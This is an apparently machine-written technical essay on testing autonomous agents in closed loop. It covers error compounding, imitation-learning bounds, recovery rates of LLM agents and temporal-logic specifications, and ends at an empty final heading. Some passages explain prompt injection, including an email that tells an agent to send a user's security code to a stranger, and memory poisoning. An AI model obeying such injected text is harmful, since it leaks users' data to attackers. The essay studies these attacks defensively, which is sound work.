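# Testing autonomous AI agents in closed loop, and what defences on their inputs leave uncovered

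## The agent, its environment and two meanings of robustness

An autonomous AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out and observes again. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots, game-playing programs and language models that operate software all work this way. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because the agent's actions change the environment and so change its later observations. An agent is robust to the extent that it keeps doing its job when something interferes, such as a dirty lens, a tool that returns a wrong answer or a person who wants the agent to fail.

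Research on the robustness of neural networks developed mostly around systems that do not operate in a closed loop, meaning that their outputs do not affect their later inputs. An image classifier, for example, labels a picture, and the label has no influence on the next picture. In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that changes too small for a person to notice could make such a classifier return a wrong label, which led to a large literature on attacks and defences. Researchers disagree about how much of this work applies to agents.

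### A car and an email assistant

Automated lane centring is the driver-assistance function that steers a car along the middle of its lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe how it typically works. A neural network finds the lane lines in a frame from the front camera. A controller then draws a path midway between the lines and computes the steering angle that follows it best. The steering mechanism turns towards that angle at a limited rate, at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second in the production system they studied. The car moves, the camera takes its next frame from a slightly different place, and the cycle repeats.

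Suppose an attacker fools the lane detector completely for one frame, so that the controller commands a 90-degree turn. The steering can turn at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives, which at 45 miles per hour shifts the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. The car must shift 0.735 metres to leave a highway lane, so a wrong output that would count as a failure for a classifier is practically harmless here. An attacker has to fool the detector frame after frame, and the loop makes that harder to plan. Once the car has begun to steer right, later frames show more of the right-hand side of the road, so an image prepared for the original path no longer matches what the camera records. Sato and colleagues had to model the car's motion to work out which frames their attack would produce.

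A language-model agent runs the same loop in text. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the model receives a request or feedback and produces an action. The action is often a call to a tool, such as a database query, and the tool's output goes back into the model. Many agents also keep a memory that they update as they go.

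*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test environment for such agents. One part of it simulates an office worker's mailbox, calendar and cloud drive, with 24 tools that read or change them. A user might ask how many appointments there are today. Some tasks in the full environment need up to 18 tool calls, and what the agent reads at the tenth call depends on what it opened, wrote or sent in the first nine. Ordinary program code then checks the mailbox, calendar and files to determine whether the agent completed the task.

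An attacker can also reach the agent through the mailbox. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text and have no formal way to tell them apart. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by adding text to material the agent reads, and the agent wrongly treats that text as instructions. Direct prompt injection comes through the user's own input and overrides the developer's instructions. Indirect prompt injection comes through third-party material, such as an email containing an order to send the user's security code to a stranger. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that AgentDojo hides such text in realistic email bodies and files, where outsiders' words would naturally appear. An injection in an email works only if the agent opens that email, so here too the agent's input depends on its earlier actions.

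### The loop in two equations

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, have a compact notation for systems of this kind. With the agent's action and memory written out, it comes to two lines:

$$(a_t, m_t) = \pi(o_t, m_{t-1})$$

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, x_t)$$

The subscript $t$ counts steps. The *policy* $\pi$ is the rule, often a neural network, that takes the agent's current observation $o_t$ and its memory $m_{t-1}$ and returns an action $a_t$ and the updated memory. The function $f$ is the environment, which turns the current state $s_t$, the action and a *disturbance* $x_t$ into the next state. For the car, the state includes its position, heading and speed. For the email assistant, it is the contents of the mailbox, calendar and drive. The observation is what the sensors or tools report about the state,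 and a disturbance may also corrupt that report. A *run*, or trajectory, is the complete sequence of states, observations and actions from the start of a task to its end.

Corso and colleagues hold the agent and the environment fixed and include both in the function $f$. Only the disturbances vary, so a sequence of them, $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, determines the whole run, $f(\mathbf{x})$.

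A disturbance is any unwanted influence on the loop, whether random or chosen by an adversary. It can act on the agent's actions, tools or memory, or on the environment, without touching the observation. Recent tests of language-model agents suggest that the point of entry matters a good deal. *AgentPerturb* (2026) corrupted information at four places in the loop and in three ways, and found that the agents' sensitivity depended more on the place than on the type of corruption. In *AndroidReality* (2026), a test of eight open-source agents that operate phones, changes to the display, such as a larger font or a rotated screen, did the most damage. Interference with the agents' actions did the least, largely because the agents tend to retry failed steps. These results may not hold for other agents or tasks.

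An *open-loop test* leaves out the second equation. The tester feeds the agent recorded or fixed inputs and scores each output, and nothing the agent does affects what it receives next. Tests on driving datasets are open-loop, and *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) found that they missed failures that clustered on particular stretches of road and appeared only when a real car drove the route. The equivalent test for a language model gives the model a single malicious tool output and examines its reply. Debenedetti and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, this way, and they designed AgentDojo so that the agent must choose which tools to call.

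### A robust answer and a robust run

The older meaning of robustness concerns one input. A policy, or a classifier, has *input-level robustness* at an observation $o$ if its output stays correct for every input within a small distance of the original. When the original output is correct and only one answer will do, that amounts to

$$\pi(o') = \pi(o) \quad \text{for every } o' \text{ with } \|o' - o\| \le \varepsilon .$$

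The formula doesn't include memory, which a classifier also lacks. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is commonly set to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The definition suits text less well because adding one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

*Closed-loop robustness* concerns whole runs: how well they keep meeting a stated requirement under a stated set of disturbances. It comes in a worst-case and an average form. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a worst-case version for agents that learn from rewards. They ask for a policy that satisfies

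$$\min_{\|\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\|_2 \le B} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] \ge \underline{R} .$$

$R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. An adversary adds a perturbation to each observation. The sequence of perturbations is $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, and its total size may not exceed the budget $B$. The expected discounted total reward must stay above the floor $\underline{R}$ for every sequence within this budget. The average form replaces the adversary with a probability distribution over disturbance sequences and measures how often a run violates the requirement. A good score on the average form is weak evidence of good worst-case performance. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that robustness to random corruption is not evidence of robustness to an adversary who adapts.

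Timing matters in the closed-loop definition because the budget covers the whole run. Kumar and colleagues observe that in the video game Pong, the agent's actions matter far more when the ball is nearing its paddle than when the ball is moving away. An adversary can concentrate its effort on those moments. The agent can recover from some wrong moves at other times, so a policy may fail the input-level test at many steps and still win the game.

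When an agent has memory, a disturbance can keep affecting its decisions after the disturbance ends. *ARB4WM* (2026) tested simulated control agents that maintain a running internal estimate of their surroundings, and found that images altered early in a run could still influence decisions after the attack had stopped. Similarly, a language-model agent can save a false note during one task and rely on it in the next, which Su and colleagues call memory poisoning.

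An agent's actions determine its later inputs. A slightly wrong movement puts a robot in a slightly different place, and such deviations may fade or add up. They added up in the robot runs of *BadWAM* (2026), where failure often came from gradual drift without any single bad action.

There is a bridge between the two definitions, though it carries little weight. If a policy gave exactly the same output under every permitted alteration, at every state a run could reach, the run would not change at all, and robustness to altered observations would follow for free. Real policies rarely manage this. A guarantee made step by step, as Kumar and colleagues note, tells nothing useful about the total reward once it fails at even one step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proved a more forgiving result.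 In their setting the agent acts on an altered observation while the environment moves on from the true state. The expected total reward that the worst adversary can take away is at most

$$2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max} \, D ,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward possible in one step, in absolute size, and $D$ is the most that any permitted alteration can shift the policy's action probabilities. So a policy whose actions barely respond to altered observations cannot lose much over a run. "Barely" is strict, however. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, the factor in front of $D$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, while the total reward of any run lies between −100 and +100 times $R_{\max}$. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless $D$ is below about one percentage point. Actual losses may be much smaller than the bound allows, but one has to run the loop to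 find out.

An adversary inside a loop can also watch and react, so some proofs that hold for single inputs no longer apply. Randomised smoothing, one of the few defences with a mathematical guarantee, adds Gaussian noise to the input. Its proof compares the distribution of noisy inputs around the original with the distribution around the altered version, and relies on the two having the same shape and differing only in position. Over a run, the adversary can see how the noise affected earlier steps and use that to choose its next alteration. The second distribution is then no longer a shifted copy of the first, so Kumar and colleagues needed a new proof.

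### Defences on the input, and the claim against them

An *input-level defence* is a measure that acts only on what enters the model, or that trains the model to withstand altered inputs. The main kinds are these:

- Cleaning alters every input before it reaches the model in the hope of destroying any tampering, for example by compressing or blurring an image.
- Detection uses a separate check, often a second model, to flag or block suspicious inputs, including emails that seem to contain injected instructions.
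- Adversarial training includes attacked inputs in the training data, together with the right answers.
- Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input so that a small alteration cannot change the result by much.
- Instruction separation trains or prompts a language model to treat text from tools as data and to take orders only from its user and developer.

Debenedetti and colleagues list another defence against prompt injection, one that isolates tool calls from the part of the agent that makes the plan. This defence falls outside the definition because it restricts what the agent can do with a bad input.

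Radanliev, Santos and Maple concluded in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (February 2026) that adversarial vulnerabilities "cannot be fully understood, or mitigated, through input-level defences alone". They divide an agent into perceptual, cognitive and executive layers, and argue that an error in perception spreads through reasoning and planning into action, and that robustness is therefore a property of the agent and its environment together. Su and colleagues made a similar argument about tool-using agents in 2025, writing that input filtering alone cannot deal with tool misuse, memory poisoning or instability over long tasks.

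The evidence from Radanliev and colleagues is weaker than their conclusion requires. They reviewed 78 studies from 2015 to 2025 and ran two standard attacks. The first changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases a classifier's error. They demonstrated it with a picture of a Labrador on MobileNetV2, a network that labels photographs. The second, the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. They tried it on 1,000 handwritten digits against a small network, and it succeeded on all of them. Neither network controls anything, and none of the experiments includes an agent in a loop. Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge this, presenting the experiments as illustrations of known behaviour and calling the risks at the cognitive and executive layers hypotheses derived from how agents are built.

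They are too pessimistic in attributing the lack of direct evidence to missing benchmarks and formal threat models for agents. Zhang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues had published formal threat models for reward-trained agents by 2021, and AgentDojo had offered a working environment for tool-using agents since 2024. However, none of these covers an agent that revises its own goals.

If "fully" is taken literally, the claim is close to a truism, since a filter on incoming email cannot repair a faulty calendar tool. A developer needs to know how much of the danger remains, for a given agent and set of disturbances, when the defences act only on inputs. The remainder is not always most of the danger. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* found that training on altered camera images also improved driving in closed loop. The method of Kumar and colleagues only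 adds noise to the agent's observations, yet it has a proven lower bound on the reward of the entire run. The proof covers altered observations within a fixed budget, but not an adversary who tampers with the agent's memory or tools.

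## How feedback absorbs or multiplies a single error

Whether a test on single inputs can be enough depends on what happens to an error after the agent has made it. A model with just one number for the state is enough to show the main possibilities. Let $x(t)$ be the sideways distance, in metres, between a vehicle and its intended path, and suppose that

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + e(t), \qquad |e(t)| \le 0.1 .$$

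The term $e(t)$ is the new error at step $t$, such as one caused by the vision system misjudging the lane. The factor $a$ multiplies the existing deviation at each step, and it depends on both the agent and the vehicle. With $a = 0.8$, the steering removes a fifth of the deviation at every step. With $a = 1$, nothing removes it, as when a robot estimates its position by counting wheel turns and never looks at a landmark. With $a = 1.05$, the deviation grows by 5 per cent per step, as can happen when a driver reverses with a trailer.

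In the first loop, a single error of 0.1 m shrinks to about 1 cm after ten more steps. In the second it stays at 10 cm, and in the third it grows to more than a metre within 50 steps. If the agent errs at every step, the remains of all its errors add up. For a vehicle that starts on its path,

$$|x(T)| \le 0.1\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1}) .$$

For $a = 0.8$, the sum in brackets never exceeds 5, so the deviation stays under 0.5 m however long the run lasts. For $a = 1$, it can reach 5 m after 50 steps, and for $a = 1.05$, about 21 m. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general version for learned models that predict many steps ahead. An error of $\varepsilon$ per step can grow roughly as $\varepsilon L^H/(L-1)$ over $H$ steps, where $L$ is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two states.

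These are worst cases, in which every error pushes the same way. Independent errors spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 m partly cancel, so the standard deviation of $x$ after 50 steps is only about 0.1 m, 0.4 m and 2 m in the three loops. Errors caused by a crooked camera or chosen by an adversary do not cancel.

### What halving the error buys

Now suppose that an input-level defence halves every error, to at most 0.05 m.

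| Factor $a$ | Largest deviation after 50 steps | The same, errors halved | First step at which it can reach 5 m | The same, errors halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 m | 0.25 m | never | never |
| 1 | 5 m | 2.5 m | 50 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 21 m | 10.5 m | 26 | 37 |

In the stable loop, the benefit is permanent. In the unstable loop, the defence delays failure by 11 steps, and each further halving of the error per step adds at most about 14 more. To keep that vehicle within 5 m for 200 steps, the defence would have to cut the error per step to about 0.014 mm, a nearly 7,000-fold reduction. Better steering that lowered $a$ from 1.05 to 0.98 would keep the vehicle within 5 m indefinitely, even with the original errors.

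A test on single inputs measures the size of $e(t)$. It can also bound the deviation over a whole run if the tester knows that the loop shrinks deviations, and by how much. With $a = 0.8$, the tester only needs to check that the error stays below 0.1 m on every input the vehicle could receive within 0.5 m of its path. A vehicle inside that band is at most $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5$ m from the path at the next step, so it never leaves the tested range. This is a simple case of input-to-state stability. With $a = 1.05$ no such band exists, and the vehicle can drift out of any range the tester chose, to places where its errors may well be larger than 0.1 m.

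In real systems, $a$ has to be measured. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) did this for simulated robot arms on twelve manipulation tasks. Such robots often plan a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry it out before planning again. Goyal nudged one action by about as much as the policy typically errs, then tracked the gap between the nudged run and an undisturbed one for 24 steps. In one condition the robot replayed the remaining actions regardless of the nudge, and in the other the policy planned again at every step. The slope of the gap's logarithm estimates the logarithm of $a$.

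Few states clearly absorbed the nudge. With replayed actions, the estimated rate would at least halve the gap over 24 steps in no more than 5.5 per cent of states on any task, and at least double it in 3 to 31 per cent. Most states fell in between. Replanning often stopped the gap from growing but rarely made it shrink. The gap also tended to grow quickly at first and then level off, so the result depends on how many steps are measured. In one lifting task, 70 per cent of demonstration states showed clear growth over eight steps, but only 21 per cent did over 24. A single figure for $a$ is therefore a simplification even for one robot doing one task.

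### Policies that learn from demonstrations

Researchers have studied compounding errors most closely in *imitation learning*, where a policy learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action from each recorded observation. Developers can easily run an open-loop test that measures how often the policy disagrees with the expert on such recordings. The theory concerns how much they can infer from this test about a run in which the policy is in control.

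Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ on the states that the expert visits. Then the policy's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon ,$$

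where $\pi^*$ is the expert. The policy has $T$ chances to make a first mistake. After it, the policy may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, and it may then pay the full cost at each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 per cent and 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 10, whereas mistakes without after-effects would cost 0.1. At 1,000 steps the bound allows failure at every step. Some problems really do show this quadratic growth, but the theorem covers every task with costs in this range, including those in which one slip is fatal. Where recovery is easy it can be far too pessimistic.

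The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. The policy first learns from the expert's runs. It then takes control itself, and the expert labels each state it gets into with the action the expert would have taken there. These examples join the training set, the policy trains again, and the cycle repeats. In this way the policy practises on the situations that its own mistakes produce. With enough rounds, the bound becomes

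$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1) .$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on the states that the successive policies visited, $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with $T$, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If a mistake cannot be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the cost can again grow with $T^2$. DAgger also needs an expert available to label new states, which can be expensive, and must let an unfinished policy take control.

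The square is not inevitable without an expert on call, however. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain behaviour cloning can avoid it under four main conditions. The training must use the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. The set of policies under consideration must include the expert's own. One set of parameters must serve all steps of the task. And the total reward of a run must lie in a fixed range from 0 to $R$, however long the run is. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the loss in total reward is then at most of order

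$$\frac{R \,\log |\Pi|}{n} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrated runs and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. The length of the task does not appear. The reason is that the proof controls the policy's behaviour over a whole run instead of bounding the error at one step and multiplying. If each step can earn a full point of reward, $R$ equals the number of steps and the loss grows linearly. It becomes quadratic again if every step has its own separate parameters. Experts that choose at random can also bring the square back.

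Foster and colleagues' result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues start instead from a given number of demonstrations and show that good training can make the error rate small enough to offset the length of the task. That bound still applies for someone who only knows the error rate from an open-loop test.

The results of Foster and colleagues also rely on the policy matching the expert exactly most of the time. That is possible when choosing among chess moves or words, but not when setting a steering angle, where the policy will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow much faster than quadratically. The proof assumes a system in which disturbances die out exponentially,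 both when it runs by itself and when the expert controls it. In the scalar example, this means $a$ is below 1 in both cases. Even so, for some problems of this kind, any smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from demonstrations has an error in use that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The demonstrations do not contain enough information for the learner to tell which system it is facing, and a response that stabilises one destabilises the other. The learner could safely do nothing, since both systems settle without intervention, but then it would fail to imitate the expert. So $a$ can be above 1 for a system under the learned policy even though it is below 1 for the same system under the expert. In a simulation of such a case, all the learned policies eventually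 did worse than random actions or no action at all.

The theorem does not cover policies that commit to several actions at a time or whose randomness depends on the state in complicated ways, and in the simulation such policies did better than ordinary cloning. Ordinary cloning also works if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert keeps the system stable. But if the system may be unstable by itself and demonstrations are the only source of information, no policy or training method avoids exponential error growth in the worst case. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) gives a physical example, the control of an unstable plasma, where cloning amplifies errors exponentially. Training on the states that the learned controller itself produces, as DAgger does, reduces the growth to a polynomial. The proof assumes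 that the learned controller is sufficiently regular.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that cloning errors can double at every step in the worst case, and that executing actions in chunks reduces this growth. A policy that simply acts on older observations achieves the same reduction. Both policies respond less to their own latest mistakes, which helps if those responses amplify the mistakes. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also recommends chunks, along with more varied demonstrations. Its guarantee for chunks, as Goyal describes it, assumes that the system damps errors at a fixed rate while the chunk runs, but Goyal's measurements rarely showed clear damping.

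It is hard to say how often the exponential case occurs in practice. Foster and colleagues also trained policies for a simulated two-legged walker, which has continuous actions, and found that longer tasks did not make imitation worse. Simchowitz and colleagues built their example to be hard. Both results are compatible with an $a$ that varies across robots and tasks.

### Constant risk and recovery in language-model agents

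Language-model agents have no obvious equivalent of metres from the path, so people often use probabilities instead. In the simplest model, every step carries the same independent risk of a fatal error. If that risk is 1 per cent, the chance of completing 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. The chance falls below one half at step 69. Halving the risk to 0.5 per cent raises success over 100 steps to 61 per cent and doubles the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Under this model, a better input filter would therefore help considerably if bad inputs cause most of the fatal errors.

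There is some evidence that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks fitted a model in which an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk probably falls as a task goes on, so agents do better than the model predicts on long tasks and worse on short ones. Agents may not be getting more reliable during a run, however. If some tasks are much riskier than others, the runs that go longest without failing will mostly be on the safer tasks, so the average risk will fall even if it is constant within each task.

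A more basic problem is that many errors are not fatal, because the agent notices a failed command and tries something else. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, illustrate the effect of recovery with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3 per cent chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5 per cent chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10 per cent of runs survive 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25 per cent chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60 per cent survive. By the same formula, if the rate of new errors is halved but there is no recovery, only about 30 per cent survive. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows why a defence that only prevents errors may do less than one that helps the agent undo them.

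Measured recovery rates vary widely. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operate computers and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. They corrected 55 per cent of errors in desktop tasks and 33 per cent in web tasks. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from only 19 per cent of its wrong steps in tool-use tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard, counting a recovery only if the agent went on to solve the whole task. That happened in 30.5 per cent of the runs that contained a mistake.

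### Errors that breed errors

The constant-risk model also assumes that a mistake leaves the risk of the next one unchanged. There is reason to doubt this for a language model, because its earlier answers become part of its input. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The model received a dictionary pairing words with numbers, and at each turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so only new errors were counted.

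Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. It is distinct from the difficulty of handling a long text, because the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. They still got worse as errors were added, so size alone did not solve the problem. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering avoided it when reasoning was switched on, at least in this task. They were just as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers, perhaps because their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Hiding older turns from the other models also helped, but that works only when the latest turn contains everything the model needs. Asking models to check their previous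 answers did not reliably help.

The experiment in Serval's follow-up paper, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), closely resembles the scalar example. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed a list of records and wrote down a running count at each step. Undisturbed, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the counts in the model's own history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and had not corrected it 20 steps later, which corresponds to $a = 1$. When every later message began with the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs. Irrelevant text before each message was also enough to cause counting errors, and the count rarely recovered from them. Serval tested only one small model, and the true counts came from a program that was always correct, which few real agents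 have.

The best evidence on newer models in realistic work comes from Rahman and colleagues, who collected 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other models. Human annotators marked the wrong steps. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. Self-conditioning is only one possible explanation. Hard tasks produce more errors throughout, and a wrong step can leave a damaged file or a false assumption that makes the next step wrong. Sinha and colleagues could separate these causes because they chose the errors themselves, whereas Rahman and colleagues observed errors as they occurred.

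An agent can also return to correct steps without recovering from its error. In 84 per cent of the failed runs in these two fields, the last step looked correct by itself. The agent had stopped making new errors, but the old one was still in the files or in its plan.

Feedback from the environment seems to matter more than whether the agent notices its mistake. In 76 per cent of cases, the software agents failed to catch their first mistake by reasoning alone, yet they still solved 72 per cent of the tasks in which they had made one. The terminal agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19 per cent of such tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to failing tests and error messages, which expose programming mistakes and confirm when they are fixed. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits Serval's result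 with the reminders.

Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those cases, no agent acted on it.

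## Stating what counts as failure over a whole run

A wrong step early in a run can ruin a task even if every later step looks correct, so a tester cannot find failures by scoring steps one at a time. The tester needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what every run must achieve or avoid, and should write it before the first run. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to define failure to fit what the agent did.

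Mistakes in a specification get counted as mistakes by the agent. τ-bench, a widely used simulation of a customer-service desk, originally had 50 airline tasks, and an audit found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was consistently higher on the sound tasks. The agents also appeared better at judging their own chances of success, because confident, correct solutions were no longer marked wrong.

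### Requirements and graded measures

A *safety requirement* forbids something for the whole run. For example, a car must never leave its lane, or an email assistant must never send a security code to a stranger. A single violation counts as failure, whatever the agent does afterwards. A *completion requirement* sets a deadline for something to happen, such as the assistant answering a question within 20 tool calls. Without a deadline, no test that ends could show a failure, because the agent might have finished one step later.

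Most specifications need to state both what the agent must never do and what it must achieve. A car can obey a rule against leaving its lane by staying parked, and an email assistant can meet the goal of removing spam by deleting the entire mailbox.

Both kinds of requirement give a yes or a no. Four graded measures add detail about the effect of a disturbance:

- Lost reward is the total reward of an undisturbed run minus that of the disturbed run.
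- Time to failure is the number of steps before the run first violates a requirement.
- Recovery time is the number of steps after a disturbance until the run is back within a stated tolerance and stays there.
- Accumulated deviation is the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs, added up over all steps.

The one-number model of a vehicle multiplies its deviation by $a$ at each step. With $a = 0.8$, a vehicle that makes a single error of 0.1 m is back within 1 cm of its path after 11 steps, and its accumulated deviation never exceeds 0.5 m. With $a = 1$, it never recovers from the same error, and its accumulated deviation reaches 5 m after 50 steps. The vehicle stays in its lane in both cases, so a check for lane departures would not distinguish them.

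Accumulated deviation can be large without any failure, as when a car changes lanes to avoid an obstacle. Language-model agents also vary from run to run without any disturbance. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it, and the agents still often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. A tester therefore has to compare the deviation after a disturbance with the usual variation between undisturbed runs.

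### A score for how nearly a run fails

Researchers who test cars and robots often use *signal temporal logic*, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, and operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" apply them over a stretch of time. Each requirement has a *robustness score* on a given run. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) sets out the standard rules for calculating it. The score of a comparison is its margin, so a distance of 6 m scores 4 m on "more than 2 m". "Always" takes the smallest score in its stretch of time, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

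Suppose that a car must always stay more than 2 m from the car ahead, and that the distances at four successive steps are 6, 4, 2.5 and 3 m. The score is

$$\rho = \min(6-2,\; 4-2,\; 2.5-2,\; 3-2) = \min(4,\; 2,\; 0.5,\; 1) = 0.5 \text{ m}.$$

A run meets the requirement if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. If the third distance had been 1.7 m, the score would have been −0.3 m.

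Nested operators can express a limit on recovery time, such as "whenever the distance falls below 2.8 m, it is back to at least 2.8 m within one step". In this run only the third distance is below 2.8 m, and the fourth is 0.2 m above that threshold, so the score is 0.2 m.

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, defined the robustness of a run as the bound on how far one could alter it, at every moment, without changing the verdict. For a close relative of signal temporal logic, they proved that the computed score never overstates this bound. Any run whose distances all stay within 0.5 m of those in the example therefore also meets the 2 m rule. They also compare two signals that must rise above 10 within two time units of dropping below −10. Both do so, but one only barely, and a little added noise makes it break the rule.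 A pass/fail check gives the two original signals the same result. Methods that search for failures use the size of the score to tell which of two passing runs is closer to failing.

The margin is measured on the run, not on the agent's inputs, so a margin of half a metre does not show how much an attacker would have to alter the camera image to cause a failure. That amount depends on the feedback. If the loop ensures that no permitted disturbance can change the distance by more than 0.4 m, one undisturbed run with a score of 0.5 m shows that none of them would cause a failure.

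The score also depends on how often the tester records the state. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) shows a path that is clear of an obstacle at every recorded step but cuts through it between two of them. Fainekos and Pappas derived conditions under which the recorded steps are sufficient. For a simple "always" rule, the score must be at least as large as the most the quantity can change between records. If the distance to the car ahead can change by at most 5 m per second and the tester records it every tenth of a second, it can dip at most 0.25 m below the record closest in time, so a score of 0.5 m is large enough.

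A minimum depends on the worst moment alone. A car that follows at exactly 2.5 m for all four steps also scores 0.5 m, although it had four near misses instead of one. Mehdipour and colleagues proposed an average instead. When a run meets an "always" requirement at every step, their score is

$$\eta = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{N} (1 + \eta_t)\Big)^{1/N} - 1 ,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the margin at step $t$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If 1 stands for 10 m, the first run scores 0.18 and the run with four near misses scores 0.05. The sign still gives the correct verdict because the method uses a different formula as soon as any step violates the rule. But the average no longer measures how much disturbance the run can tolerate. Taking 0.6 m off every distance would break the rule in both runs. It is simplest to report the minimum together with the number of steps that had less than, say, 1 m to spare.

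### Three success rates for an agent under attack

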